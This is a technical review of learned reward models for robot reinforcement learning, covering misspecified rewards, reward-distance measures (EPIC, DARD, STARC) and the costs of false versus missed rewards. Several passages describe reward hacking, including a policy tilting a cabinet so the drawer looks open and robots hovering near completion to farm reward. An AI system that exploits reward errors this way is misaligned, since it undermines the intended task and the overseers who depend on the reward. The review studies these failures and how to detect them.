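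The Feeding result also shows that a reward can be at fault without being useless. The policy still succeeded 60% of the time. Its true return was negative because the true reward also accounts for factors other than success, such as spilled food and the force on the person.

### A case where the optimizer fell short

Tien and colleagues also trained reward models for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three amounts of preference data. As before, each pair lists the policy trained on the learned reward first.

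| Preference pairs | Learned return | True return | What the learned returns point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 vs. 1,101 | 1,627 vs. 3,447 | The reward |
| 7,140 | 684 vs. 676 | 2,968 vs. 3,447 | Nearly tied |
| 52,326 | 191 vs. 816 | 1,237 vs. 3,447 | The optimizer |

With the most data, the reward model assigned the good policy more than four times the total reward of the policy trained on that model. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute the poor result to reinforcement learning and expect longer training with more careful tuning to fix it.

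The reward model trained on 52,326 pairs was the only one of the three that clearly ranked the good policy above the trained one. Yet the policy's true return was much lower than with 7,140 pairs, so judging by true returns alone, one would wrongly conclude that the larger dataset was harmful.

The middle row is inconclusive. The totals differ by 8 out of about 680, or around 1%, and variation between training runs could easily reverse that difference. Under a strict reading of the test, the reward is at fault because the worse policy has the higher total. A more cautious conclusion is that the reward barely distinguished two policies whose true returns differed by almost 500.

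Even the result in the last row doesn't prove that optimizing the learned reward would produce a good policy. Better tuning might produce the fast runner, or it might produce a third behavior with a learned return above 816 but a poor true return.

### Totals from two reward models

The three models assigned the HalfCheetah reference policy learned returns of 1,101, 676 and 816, though its behavior and true return were the same in each comparison. In Reacher, the totals were −6.0, −14.9 and 3.4, so even the sign differed between models.

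We should expect total rewards to differ between models, because the models have no common unit. When all episodes have the same length, two models can favor the same policy even though their rewards differ in scale and by a constant. Preference data don't determine the constant, and the scale depends on how confident the model became during training.

Choosing the learned reward with the largest total can lead to a poor policy. The policies trained on the three Reacher rewards had returns of −1.1, −12.0 and 45.0 as measured by those rewards. The policy with 45.0 had a true return of −42.7, much worse than the others' −13.3 and −11.9.

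Its success rate was the highest of the three, at 10% compared with 4% and 5%. The measures can give different rankings because the true reward in Reacher also penalizes large actions, which fast spinning probably requires. Anyone comparing reward models by their policies has to decide beforehand which true outcome counts.

Rescaling can put two reward models' totals in the same range, for instance by subtracting each model's average score on a shared set of rollouts and dividing by its standard deviation. But rescaling doesn't show whether the high scores went to the right behavior. To check that, the experimenter needs true outcomes, either for a shared set of rollouts that both models rank or for new policies trained on each reward.

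### Learned return and success across checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Measuring the learned reward and the true success rate at each checkpoint shows whether a higher reward still goes with a higher success rate as the policy changes. These measurements can reveal failures absent from earlier recordings, because the policy produces the test data itself.

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in the LIBERO simulator. They trained policies to close a drawer (Task 28) and a microwave (Task 33), using rewards from either their own Dream2Reward model or Robo-Dopamine. The policies learned from scratch with SAC for 300,000 steps, with five seeds for each reward model. Every 5,000 steps, they tested the current policy on 10 attempts. They did not use the simulator's success signal in training.

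With Dream2Reward, the policies reached almost full success on both tasks. With Robo-Dopamine, they solved neither. The table gives the results for the microwave.

| Reward used for training | Normalized reward minus success rate, last quarter of training | Success rate in the top-scoring fifth of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Dream2Reward | 0.001 in size | 100% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.222 | 0.5% |

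Both figures need careful interpretation, even though the second row looks like clear reward hacking. The 0.222 is a reward, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus a success rate. These are different quantities, so a normalized reward of 0.5 doesn't mean that the robot should succeed half the time.

Since the Robo-Dopamine policies almost never closed the microwave, their success rate late in training was presumably close to 0. The gap between normalized reward and success rate would then be nearly the same as the reward, about 0.22, which isn't high on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that had done nothing useful since the start of training could have the same gap if its idle behavior scored 0.22.

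The success rate of the top-scoring fifth avoids the problem of units because it depends only on the order of the checkpoints. With five runs of 60 checkpoints each, this group would have about 600 test attempts, so 0.5% is roughly three successes. But if hardly any checkpoint succeeds, a fifth chosen at random would do about as badly. The result therefore shows that a high reward was no sign of success in these runs, but not that the reward would rank a successful policy below a failing one.

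The plot of all the checkpoints is more informative. At many Robo-Dopamine checkpoints, the optimizer had found behavior that earned more reward but came no closer to completing the task. Individual points are noisy, since a success rate from 10 attempts can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

A correlation across checkpoints can also overstate how well reward tracks success, because both may rise simply with training time. Comparing different seeds at the same training step would remove this shared trend.

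The optimization verification test would help explain the failure. The policy trained with Dream2Reward can close the microwave, so it is a suitable reference. Scoring its rollouts with Robo-Dopamine, the same way as during training, would show whether closing the microwave earns more total reward than what the failed policies learned to do. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Separate, earlier experiments make it less likely that the microwave task was too hard for SAC. Liang and colleagues had used SAC on the same drawer and microwave tasks, which they chose because a plain success reward eventually brings the success rate close to 100%. Their reward model also made learning two to four times faster than the plain success reward did.

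### What the Robo-Dopamine policy received at each step

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on the standardized progress level,

$$r_t = \frac{p_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $p_t$ is Robo-Dopamine's progress score at step $t$. They estimated the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ from rollouts collected before training and then kept them fixed. The policy received this value directly at every step, without the potential-based shaping or completion reward of the original Robo-Dopamine system.

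An untrained robot rarely gets far with a task, so $\mu$ was probably low. If $\mu$ was 0.2 and $\sigma$ was 0.1, a robot stuck at a progress score of 0.6 would receive a reward of 4 at every step. If success ends the episode, the robot can again earn more by hovering there than by finishing.

Whether this happened depends on the rules of the episode, which the paper doesn't state. If every attempt ran for a fixed number of steps and accurate scores stayed high after the microwave closed, finishing early would give the highest total reward. If success ended the attempt, the reward scheme could explain some or all of the failure.

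The formula also suited one model's score better than the other's, even though using it for both made the experiment look controlled. Dream2Reward scores how the scene is changing, so its score is low when the robot stands still, and the robot has little incentive to stay there. Robo-Dopamine scores progress, and its score can remain high during a stall.

The experiment is good evidence that Robo-Dopamine's raw progress level was a poor reward for this policy, but much weaker evidence about how well the model estimates progress or about the complete Robo-Dopamine method.

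### Robo-Dopamine's own policy results

Tan and colleagues averaged 95.2% success with the complete method on eight real-robot tasks, including fitting a block onto pegs, folding a towel and capping a pen. Policies that only imitated 50 demonstrations succeeded 9.8% of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, the robot needs about 150 practice attempts, or roughly an hour, to reach a 95% success rate. The caption of the results table instead defines the count as the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate. By that definition, the robot would succeed about 76% of the time after 150 attempts.

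These experiments differed from the microwave task in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Microwave task in LIBERO | Robo-Dopamine's real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | Standardized progress level | Discounted change in progress, plus 1 at completion |
| Reward model | Frozen, with no adaptation to the task | Fine-tuned on one human demonstration |
| Camera views for the reward | One external camera | External and wrist cameras |
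| Starting policy | Untrained | Initialized from 20 to 30 demonstrations |
| Human help during practice | None | A person corrected unsafe actions |
| Outcome | Not solved | 95.2% average success |

The two results are compatible because a progress model can support good training as part of one system and fail when another system uses its raw scores.

In Tan and colleagues' ablations, removing the one-demonstration adaptation lowered average success on three real tasks from 85.0% to 63.2%. This 21.8-point drop was about half the drop from removing the shaping. Without the adaptation, the researchers observed, the model sometimes gave positive rewards to poor actions and negative rewards to good ones. They didn't report a run with both components removed, which would have been closer to the LIBERO experiment.

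The ablations also kept the human help. The corrections may have protected the policy from errors in the reward, since the robot had less time to discover behavior that scores too highly when a person stepped in. The corrected attempts joined the demonstrations that the policy kept imitating during practice, so some of the 95.2% may come from imitation. The 68.0% reached with a plain success reward suggests that a robot can learn a good deal on these tasks without progress scores.

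Unfamiliar scenes probably don't explain the failure in LIBERO, because Robo-Dopamine's training data included 1.33 million samples from that simulator. Tan and colleagues also used the shaped reward successfully in LIBERO, but they started from large pretrained policies that could already do some of the tasks. Repeating the microwave experiment with the shaped reward and an untrained policy would show how much of the failure came from how the policy received its scores. If the policy still failed, repeating the experiment with the adapted reward model would show how much came from the scores themselves.

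## Does accuracy on recorded attempts predict the policy that results?

Testing a reward model on recorded attempts takes much less effort than training a robot with it, but the test is useful only if models that do better on recordings also tend to produce better policies. This was true in recent robot experiments, though a model with a very low average error can still produce a bad policy.

### Lower error and better policies in Robomimic

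Lee and colleagues tested the link on three simulated manipulation tasks from Robomimic: lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The reward was a progress grade from 1 to 5 for the whole attempt. They had chosen this grade over a success label and a continuous progress value.

The simulator supplied the true grades, and Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, to predict them from video. To get reward models of varying quality, they used the original VLM and checkpoints from several stages of fine-tuning. They measured each model's mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between predicted and true grades, on held-out attempts. They then trained policies to convergence with each model. Models with lower MAE tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of $r = 0.83$.

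If the relationship is linear, accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in policy performance. That is a large share, probably in part because the reward models were checkpoints of one VLM, which likely makes fewer errors of every kind as it improves. Two models with different training data could have the same average error and make very different mistakes.

The training method also limited how much unfamiliar behavior the policies could try. Lee and colleagues used DSRL, which starts from a diffusion policy already trained on demonstrations. A diffusion policy turns random noise into actions. DSRL leaves this policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it, so the robot mostly chooses among motions the policy has already learned, which resemble ordinary recordings.

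### Agreement on real arms and in LIBERO

Lee and colleagues also trained a real arm on two tasks with three sources of reward. They tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | MAE on their benchmark | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
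| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policy on both tasks. But two models can be ranked in only two ways, so this agreement adds little evidence to the simulated result.

The benchmark average is also only a rough guide to a reward model's error on any one robot. RoboReward 8B's error ranges from 0.10 to 1.39 across the benchmark's source datasets. The source closest to this experiment is probably Bridge, since the arm's starting policy came from BridgeData V2. On those recordings, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.53, compared with 0.77 for RoboReward 8B and 1.00 for Gemini Robotics-ER. If error on similar recordings predicts the resulting policy, GPT-5 mini's rewards should produce the best policy of the three, but Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy with them.

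Liang and colleagues found similar agreement when they compared the three versions of Robometer that differed only in their training signals. The version trained with failed rollouts had ranked attempts best in LIBERO, and policies also learned fastest with it on LIBERO's drawer and microwave tasks, with five seeds per model. These policies learned from scratch, so familiar starting behavior can't explain the agreement. The evidence is still limited to three closely related models and two tasks.

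### Error and ranking can disagree

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by average error, while Liang and colleagues emphasized ranking. The choice can change which model looks better. Suppose three attempts deserve grades of 1, 2 and 4. A model that grades them 2, 3 and 5 has a mean absolute error of 1, and so does a model that grades all three 2. The first model preserves every difference between the attempts, but the second gives the robot nothing to learn from because it grades them all the same.

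Real models show a milder version of this. RoboReward 8B has a lower error than the 4B version on Lee and colleagues' benchmark (0.665 compared with 0.845), but it ranks attempts slightly worse on the unseen real scenes that Liang and colleagues recorded (a Kendall's tau of 0.47 compared with 0.50). A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data has an error between those two (0.75) but ranks attempts better than both (a tau of 0.55). The two tests use different recordings as well as different measures, so some of the disagreement may come from the scenes.

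### Low error doesn't guarantee low regret

The regret of a policy is the true return it loses compared with the best available policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved three results about how regret depends on a reward model's expected error, meaning its average error over the distribution that the recordings come from:

- A sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case.
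- For any fixed expected error, there are realistic data distributions that allow a model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.
- Similar problems persist with regularization, which penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy.

The guarantee and the warning are compatible because the error level that counts as "sufficiently low" exists for each distribution of recordings, but no single level works for all of them. A larger test set from the same distribution doesn't solve this, because it only estimates the expected error more precisely, and the problem remains even when that error is known exactly.

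### A rare behavior with a high score

An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a robot can open the middle drawer, stall in front of it, or tilt the whole cabinet so that the drawer looks open on camera. Tilting is very rare in the recordings. Model A is accurate on everything else but gives tilting a perfect score. Model B is much less accurate overall.

| Behavior | Share of recordings | True reward | Model A | Model B |
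|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Stalls | 49.9% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Tilts the cabinet | 0.1% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| **Average error** | | | **0.051** | **0.30** |

Model A's error is about six times lower than Model B's. Yet a policy that maximizes Model A's score always tilts the cabinet, while one that maximizes Model B's always opens the drawer. After training, when every rollout tilts the cabinet, Model A's average error rises to 1.

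A test set of 1,000 recordings would contain no tilting about 37% of the time. Even if it contained one case, the average error would rise by only 0.001.

For tilting to score at least as high as opening the drawer, the model's errors on the two behaviors must add up to at least 1. The expected error is smallest when all of that error is on tilting, which makes up 0.1% of the data and so contributes 0.001. An expected error below 0.001 therefore guarantees that opening the drawer scores highest. But if tilting made up only one recording in a million, the expected error would have to be below 0.000001 to guarantee this. Whatever expected error the designer accepts, the model can stay within it and still give a badly wrong score to a rare enough behavior.

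Regularization helps in some versions of this example. A common form subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices have moved from those of a reference policy. If the reference policy behaves as in the recordings, the best policy chooses behavior $b$ with probability proportional to

$$q(b)\, e^{\hat r(b)/\beta},$$

where $q(b)$ is the behavior's share of the recordings and $\hat r(b)$ its learned reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the robot tilts the cabinet in only 0.3% of attempts and opens the drawer in almost all the others.

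If the scores have no upper limit and Model A gives tilting a score of 2, the model's average error rises only from 0.051 to 0.052. But with the same penalty, the robot tilts the cabinet in about 99% of attempts. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reduces tilting to under 1%. The robot then opens the drawer only 71% of the time, because the stronger penalty also keeps its behavior close to the recorded attempts, including their stalling.

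High preference accuracy gives no better protection, as the failed Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching policies showed.

### Comparing rewards directly with EPIC

When the true reward is available, as in a simulator, we can compare it with the learned reward without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes the difference huge without changing which policy is best. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs also differ very little, even though they favor opposite policies.

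Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores harmless differences. It begins by removing any potential-based shaping from each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping raises the potential of state $s$ by 1, the reward for leaving $s$ falls by 1, and so does the average reward for leaving $s$. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels.

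EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, or steps from one state to the next, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Under EPIC, two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and potential-based shaping. The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

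EPIC distance also ignores a constant added to the reward at every step. When success ends the episode, such a constant can determine whether a robot finishes the task or hovers without finishing. If the comparison includes only the steps before the end, a progress score and the same score minus 1 have an EPIC distance of 0.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. If $\pi_A$ is the best policy for the true reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ the best policy for the learned reward $R_B$, then

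$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D(R_A,R_B),$$

where $G_A$ is the expected true return and $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the size of the true rewards. At any time step, neither policy may make a transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the chosen set.

The factor $K$ weakens the bound when coverage is poor. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a size of 0.5, and the distance is an excellent 0.01. If one of the policies uses some transition 100 times as often as it appears in the data, the bound on regret is 800. No policy can earn more than 100 in this task, so the bound gives no information about the regret.

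To show the effect of coverage, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which a simulated point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared it with a reward learned by regression on the true reward values.

| Reward | Distance on random behavior | Distance on expert behavior | Distance on a mixture | True return of the trained policy |
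|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. On random behavior or expert behavior alone, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the regression model does, even though it produces a far worse policy. This is because random movement rarely reaches the spot and the expert has no reason to go there. The problem shows up on the mixture, which contains attempts that get around the wall and then wander.

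### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC samples states independently, so it computes the reward of transitions that can't happen. For example, it might pair an arm resting at its base with the same arm holding the drawer handle one time step later. A formula for the reward can handle that pair, but a neural network trained on real motion may return almost anything.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random states with states that could plausibly come next. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a transition model $T$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action:

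$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

In DARD, $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. DARD then uses the same correlation formula as EPIC and also ignores shaping and positive scaling.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. A policy trained on a reward learned by regression had a true return of 82.3, about as good as the 82.4 from training on the true reward. A policy trained on a reward learned from preferences had a true return of only 32.8. On random behavior, EPIC wrongly placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward (0.165 compared with 0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, although the gap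 is small for such different policies.

One term in DARD's formula still pairs $S'$ with $S''$, even though $S''$ follows $s'$ and may not follow $S'$. The transition model must also be valid wherever the policy will run.

A bigger problem for robots is that DARD works poorly when neighboring transitions have almost the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of short time steps with a smooth reward, such as distance to the goal. Progress scores fit that description. If a drawer takes 100 steps to open, the true progress changes by about 0.01 per step, and an error of 0.02 in the score could hide that change.

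### STARC and the order of all policies

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances that treat two rewards as equivalent exactly when they put all policies in the same order in a given environment. One version begins by adjusting each reward with the formula

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under any fixed policy, such as random actions. The next steps are to divide each adjusted reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) multiplies that distance by 0.5 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

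Like EPIC, STARC ignores shaping and scaling. It also ignores how a reward varies across the possible results of an action, as long as the expected reward stays the same. If a pull opens the drawer half the time, STARC treats a reward of 1 for each opening as equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for each pull. EPIC can give these two rewards a positive distance even though they favor the same policies.

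For a STARC distance $d$, there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

$$L\,d \;\le\; \frac{\text{worst-case regret}}{\text{best true return} - \text{worst true return}} \;\le\; U\,d.$$

Worst-case regret is calculated over every change from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as high. It is low if and only if the distance between the learned and true rewards is small. EPIC doesn't provide an upper or a lower bound on this regret when it is measured as a share of the possible range of returns.

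Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with actual regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Distances were much harder to estimate on the simulated reaching arm. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, so they could help choose among reward models, but they are too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

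Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that computing the value function $V^\pi$ can also take about as much work as learning a policy, which a direct comparison is supposed to avoid. They focus instead on transitions missing from the data. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. When most transitions are missing from the sample, the averages in EPIC and DARD become unreliable. SRRD, the distance they propose, adds further averages to the formula to make it less sensitive to missing transitions.

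All these distances need a reference reward for individual transitions. A person's judgment of a whole attempt doesn't provide one directly, so the distances are easier to use in simulation than on a real arm. Wulfe and colleagues left tasks with camera images to future work.

### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

A slower check is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy from scratch and measure its true return. The 2023 experiments by McKinney and colleagues use small simulated tasks, but they show why a good policy trained alongside the reward isn't enough evidence that the reward is good.

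In HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, they alternated between training a policy and collecting preferences about its behavior. They varied the policy's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of preferences the same. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More practice for the original policy improved it but made the new policies worse.

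Their explanation is that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips to compare, so the reward model gets few examples of the clumsy running that a new policy goes through first. If the clips in a held-out test come from the same skilled policy, they also contain little clumsy running, which limits what the test can show.

A grid with two rooms showed a different failure. The task was to stay in the inner room, and the original policy rarely left it, so the data barely constrained the reward for the outer room. Some of the learned rewards had their highest values there, and several new policies earned almost no true return. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, these accidental peaks shrank, and every new policy did at least as well as the original.

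### Rankings of rewards depend on the training setup

Training a policy on a reward tests the learning algorithm as well as the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters, using hand-written rewards in a simple grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it first has to find water.

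Each reward assigned a number to each of four states, in which the agent was hungry, thirsty, both or neither. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true performance. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Kendall's tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
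| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.11 means that only about 55% of pairs of rewards rank in the same order under both learning rates. The discount-factor results are less surprising, because changing the discount factor changes which policy a reward favors. The learning rate doesn't affect that, so the low tau between learning rates is better evidence that a reward can suit one setup and not another.

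Two features of the study may exaggerate the effect. Booth and colleagues added up performance over all of training, so a reward that leads to a good policy slowly can rank low. They also averaged only ten runs per reward, so chance can reorder rewards that perform about equally. But chance doesn't explain all the differences. They reran one reward 1,000 times at each of two discount factors, and it performed several times better with 0.8 than with 0.99.

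The study also had 30 people with reinforcement learning experience write rewards for the same task. Most rated how good each situation was without considering how the numbers would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The highest-return policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Accurate judgments of single moments can still add up to a return that is highest for a bad policy, so frame-by-frame accuracy is limited evidence about a robot's reward model.

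### How far the two cases are compatible

The correlation in Robomimic is consistent with the results by Fluri and colleagues. It describes what usually happened across a set of related reward models, and a correlation of 0.83 leaves room for an accurate model that trains a bad policy. The theorems show that such a model can exist, but they don't establish how common such models are.

High error on ordinary attempts is a good reason to reject a reward model, but low error is weaker evidence in its favor, and it gets weaker the further training moves the policy from the recorded behavior. DSRL keeps the policy near its demonstrations, so recorded attempts remain fairly representative of what it does. A policy that learns from scratch can move much further away. An average over old recordings may also hide a kind of failure that becomes common during training.

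Lee and colleagues' comparison is also limited because it used the same learning method for every reward model. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that even a reliable ranking might not carry over to another algorithm or discount factor. It is unclear how much the ranking would change, because Booth and colleagues tested hand-written rewards in a grid world, which differ from reward models that take video as input.

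Measuring the error again on the new policy's own rollouts would catch many failures that old recordings miss, and it doesn't require many labels. If the robot has learned to tilt the cabinet in half of its attempts, the chance that 20 random rollouts include no tilting is about one in a million.

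## Do false rewards do more harm than missed ones?

False rewards usually do more harm than missed ones. Training makes rewarded behavior more frequent, so a policy keeps repeating whatever earned it a false reward. A missed success does not reinforce a mistake in this way. If a robot opens a drawer ten times and the reward model recognizes only five of the successes, those five rewards still favor opening the drawer. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* for robots that learn from camera images. They expected false negatives to slow learning and perhaps leave the policy slightly suboptimal, as long as other successes are still rewarded.

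They also put a limit on the loss. Suppose opening a drawer beyond 54 mm counts as a success, but the model rewards only an opening of 100 mm. The best policy for that reward still passes 54 mm on its way to 100 mm. In general, the best policy for such a reward reaches a true success at most $d$ steps later than the ideal policy, where $d$ is the largest number of steps needed to get from one successful state to another.

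### When missed successes are worse

The argument fails when successes are so rare that missing most of them can leave the robot with no reward. Suppose the starting policy opens the drawer in 5% of attempts and the robot practices 50 times. The chance of at least one success is 92%, but if the reward model misses 80% of successes, the chance of at least one reward is 40%. In the other 60% of training runs, the robot has nothing to learn from, even if the model never gives a false positive.

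False positives do more damage when successes are rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and the reward model recognizes every success but wrongly accepts 5% of failures. It then gives 5 true rewards and about 5 false ones, so about half of the rewarded attempts are failures.

Systematic misses are worse than random ones. If the arm hides the drawer from the camera whenever the robot uses a certain grasp, the reward model may miss every success with that grasp. The robot can still learn the task if it sometimes succeeds with another grasp, but otherwise it never receives a reward.

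### Randomly flipped rewards in a reaching task

Lin and colleagues tested their intuition with a robot arm that had to move its tip to a target. In some training runs, they changed negative rewards to positive ones with a set probability. In others, they changed positive rewards to negative ones. The arm could learn the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

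The experiment doesn't directly test whether false rewards attract a policy, because random flips don't favor any particular wrong place. If the reward is 1 at the target and −1 elsewhere, flipping 30% of the negative rewards raises the average away from the target to −0.4, while flipping 30% of the positive rewards lowers the average at the target to 0.4. In both cases the average is 1.4 higher at the target than elsewhere, so the best policy is the same if episodes have a fixed length.

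The extra harm therefore probably came from noise during learning. An untrained arm spends most of its time away from the target, so false positives corrupt many more rewards than false negatives do. If the arm spends 5 of 50 steps at the target, a 30% false-positive rate adds about 13 false rewards to the 5 true ones. A 30% false-negative rate leaves 3 or 4 true rewards and no false ones.

A learned reward model tends to repeat its errors whenever it sees the same behavior, and a policy can exploit those errors. Random flips may therefore understate the harm from false positives. They also understate the harm from always missing a certain kind of success.

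Lin and colleagues accepted a huge number of missed rewards to avoid false ones entirely. Their method gave a positive reward only if the camera image exactly matched an image of the goal. Two real images are almost never identical, so they also used goal relabeling, which trains on past attempts as if the position the robot reached had been its goal.

On a real Sawyer arm, this was not enough. Training diverged, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the large number of negative rewards, many of them false. They fixed this by making about 45% of the training examples positive and discarding examples that looked like missed successes, which had a negative reward but a learned value estimate high enough to suggest that the robot had already arrived. With these corrections, the arm ended up about as close to its target as one trained on the true reward, so missed successes alone can ruin training.

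### Many small false rewards in games

In a 2024 experiment, Huang and colleagues tied reward errors to particular places in a game instead of using random flips. They used the game's internal state to reward an agent for reaching subgoals. One version removed the reward from a set percentage of these subgoals. The other kept every subgoal reward and added a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. As the percentage grew, final scores fell more with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

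The same percentage of false and missed rewards represents different amounts of error here. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Huang and colleagues wrote 97 instructions, so omitting 10% of the subgoals would remove about 10 rewards. If a map has 10,000 locations, false rewards averaging 0.1 at 10% of them add up to 100, the same total as 100 subgoals worth 1 each. The result shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing ones, but not that a single false reward does more harm than a single missed one.

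The agents could also earn the game's own reward for reaching the final goal, so they would still have had a correct, if rare, signal even if the reward model had missed every subgoal. A robot trained only on a reward model has no such fallback. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their extremely sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct attempts can help exploration.

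### The argument from pessimistic values

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer missed rewards over false ones. They treat the reward model's output as an estimate $h(s)$ of $V^*(s)$, the best return available from state $s$. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and takes another 100 steps, $V^*(s)$ is about 0.37 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the model's output wrongly implies that most of the task is done and only 20 steps remain, $h(s)$ is about 0.82.

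They call an estimate pessimistic if, in every state,

$$\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \ge h(s).$$

The value assigned to a state must therefore be no higher than the best action's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Their argument then uses an earlier bound on the return a policy loses when its training relies on such estimates. Apart from a constant factor, the part of the bound that depends on the estimates is

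$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is lower when training relies more on the estimates, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best return under the modified reward. Underestimates increase the sum on the left, but only along the path of the best policy $\pi^*$, which doesn't change during training. Overestimates increase the sum on the right along the path of the learned policy $\pi$. Because training steers $\pi$ toward states with high estimates, it can encounter more and more of them. If the estimates are pessimistic, the sum on the right is never above zero.

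This is stronger support for consistently low estimates, such as half the true value everywhere, than for isolated misses. Suppose a state is correctly estimated at 0.99, but the best action from it leads to a state estimated at 0 instead of 1. Nothing then justifies the 0.99, so the missed reward violates the pessimism condition just as an overestimate would. The comparison is also between upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't mean a greater actual loss.

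### BIMI, a more cautious reward

To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues proposed BIMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. It replaces a continuous similarity score with a single reward when the score passes a threshold, so an agent can't collect a mediocre score repeatedly. It then reduces the reward for instructions that seem to succeed too often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\; 0\big).$$

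The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The term $p(l)$ is the share of recent steps at which the model classified instruction $l$ as fulfilled. A detected success earns a reward of 0.98 if that share is 2%, and 0.40 if it is 60%.

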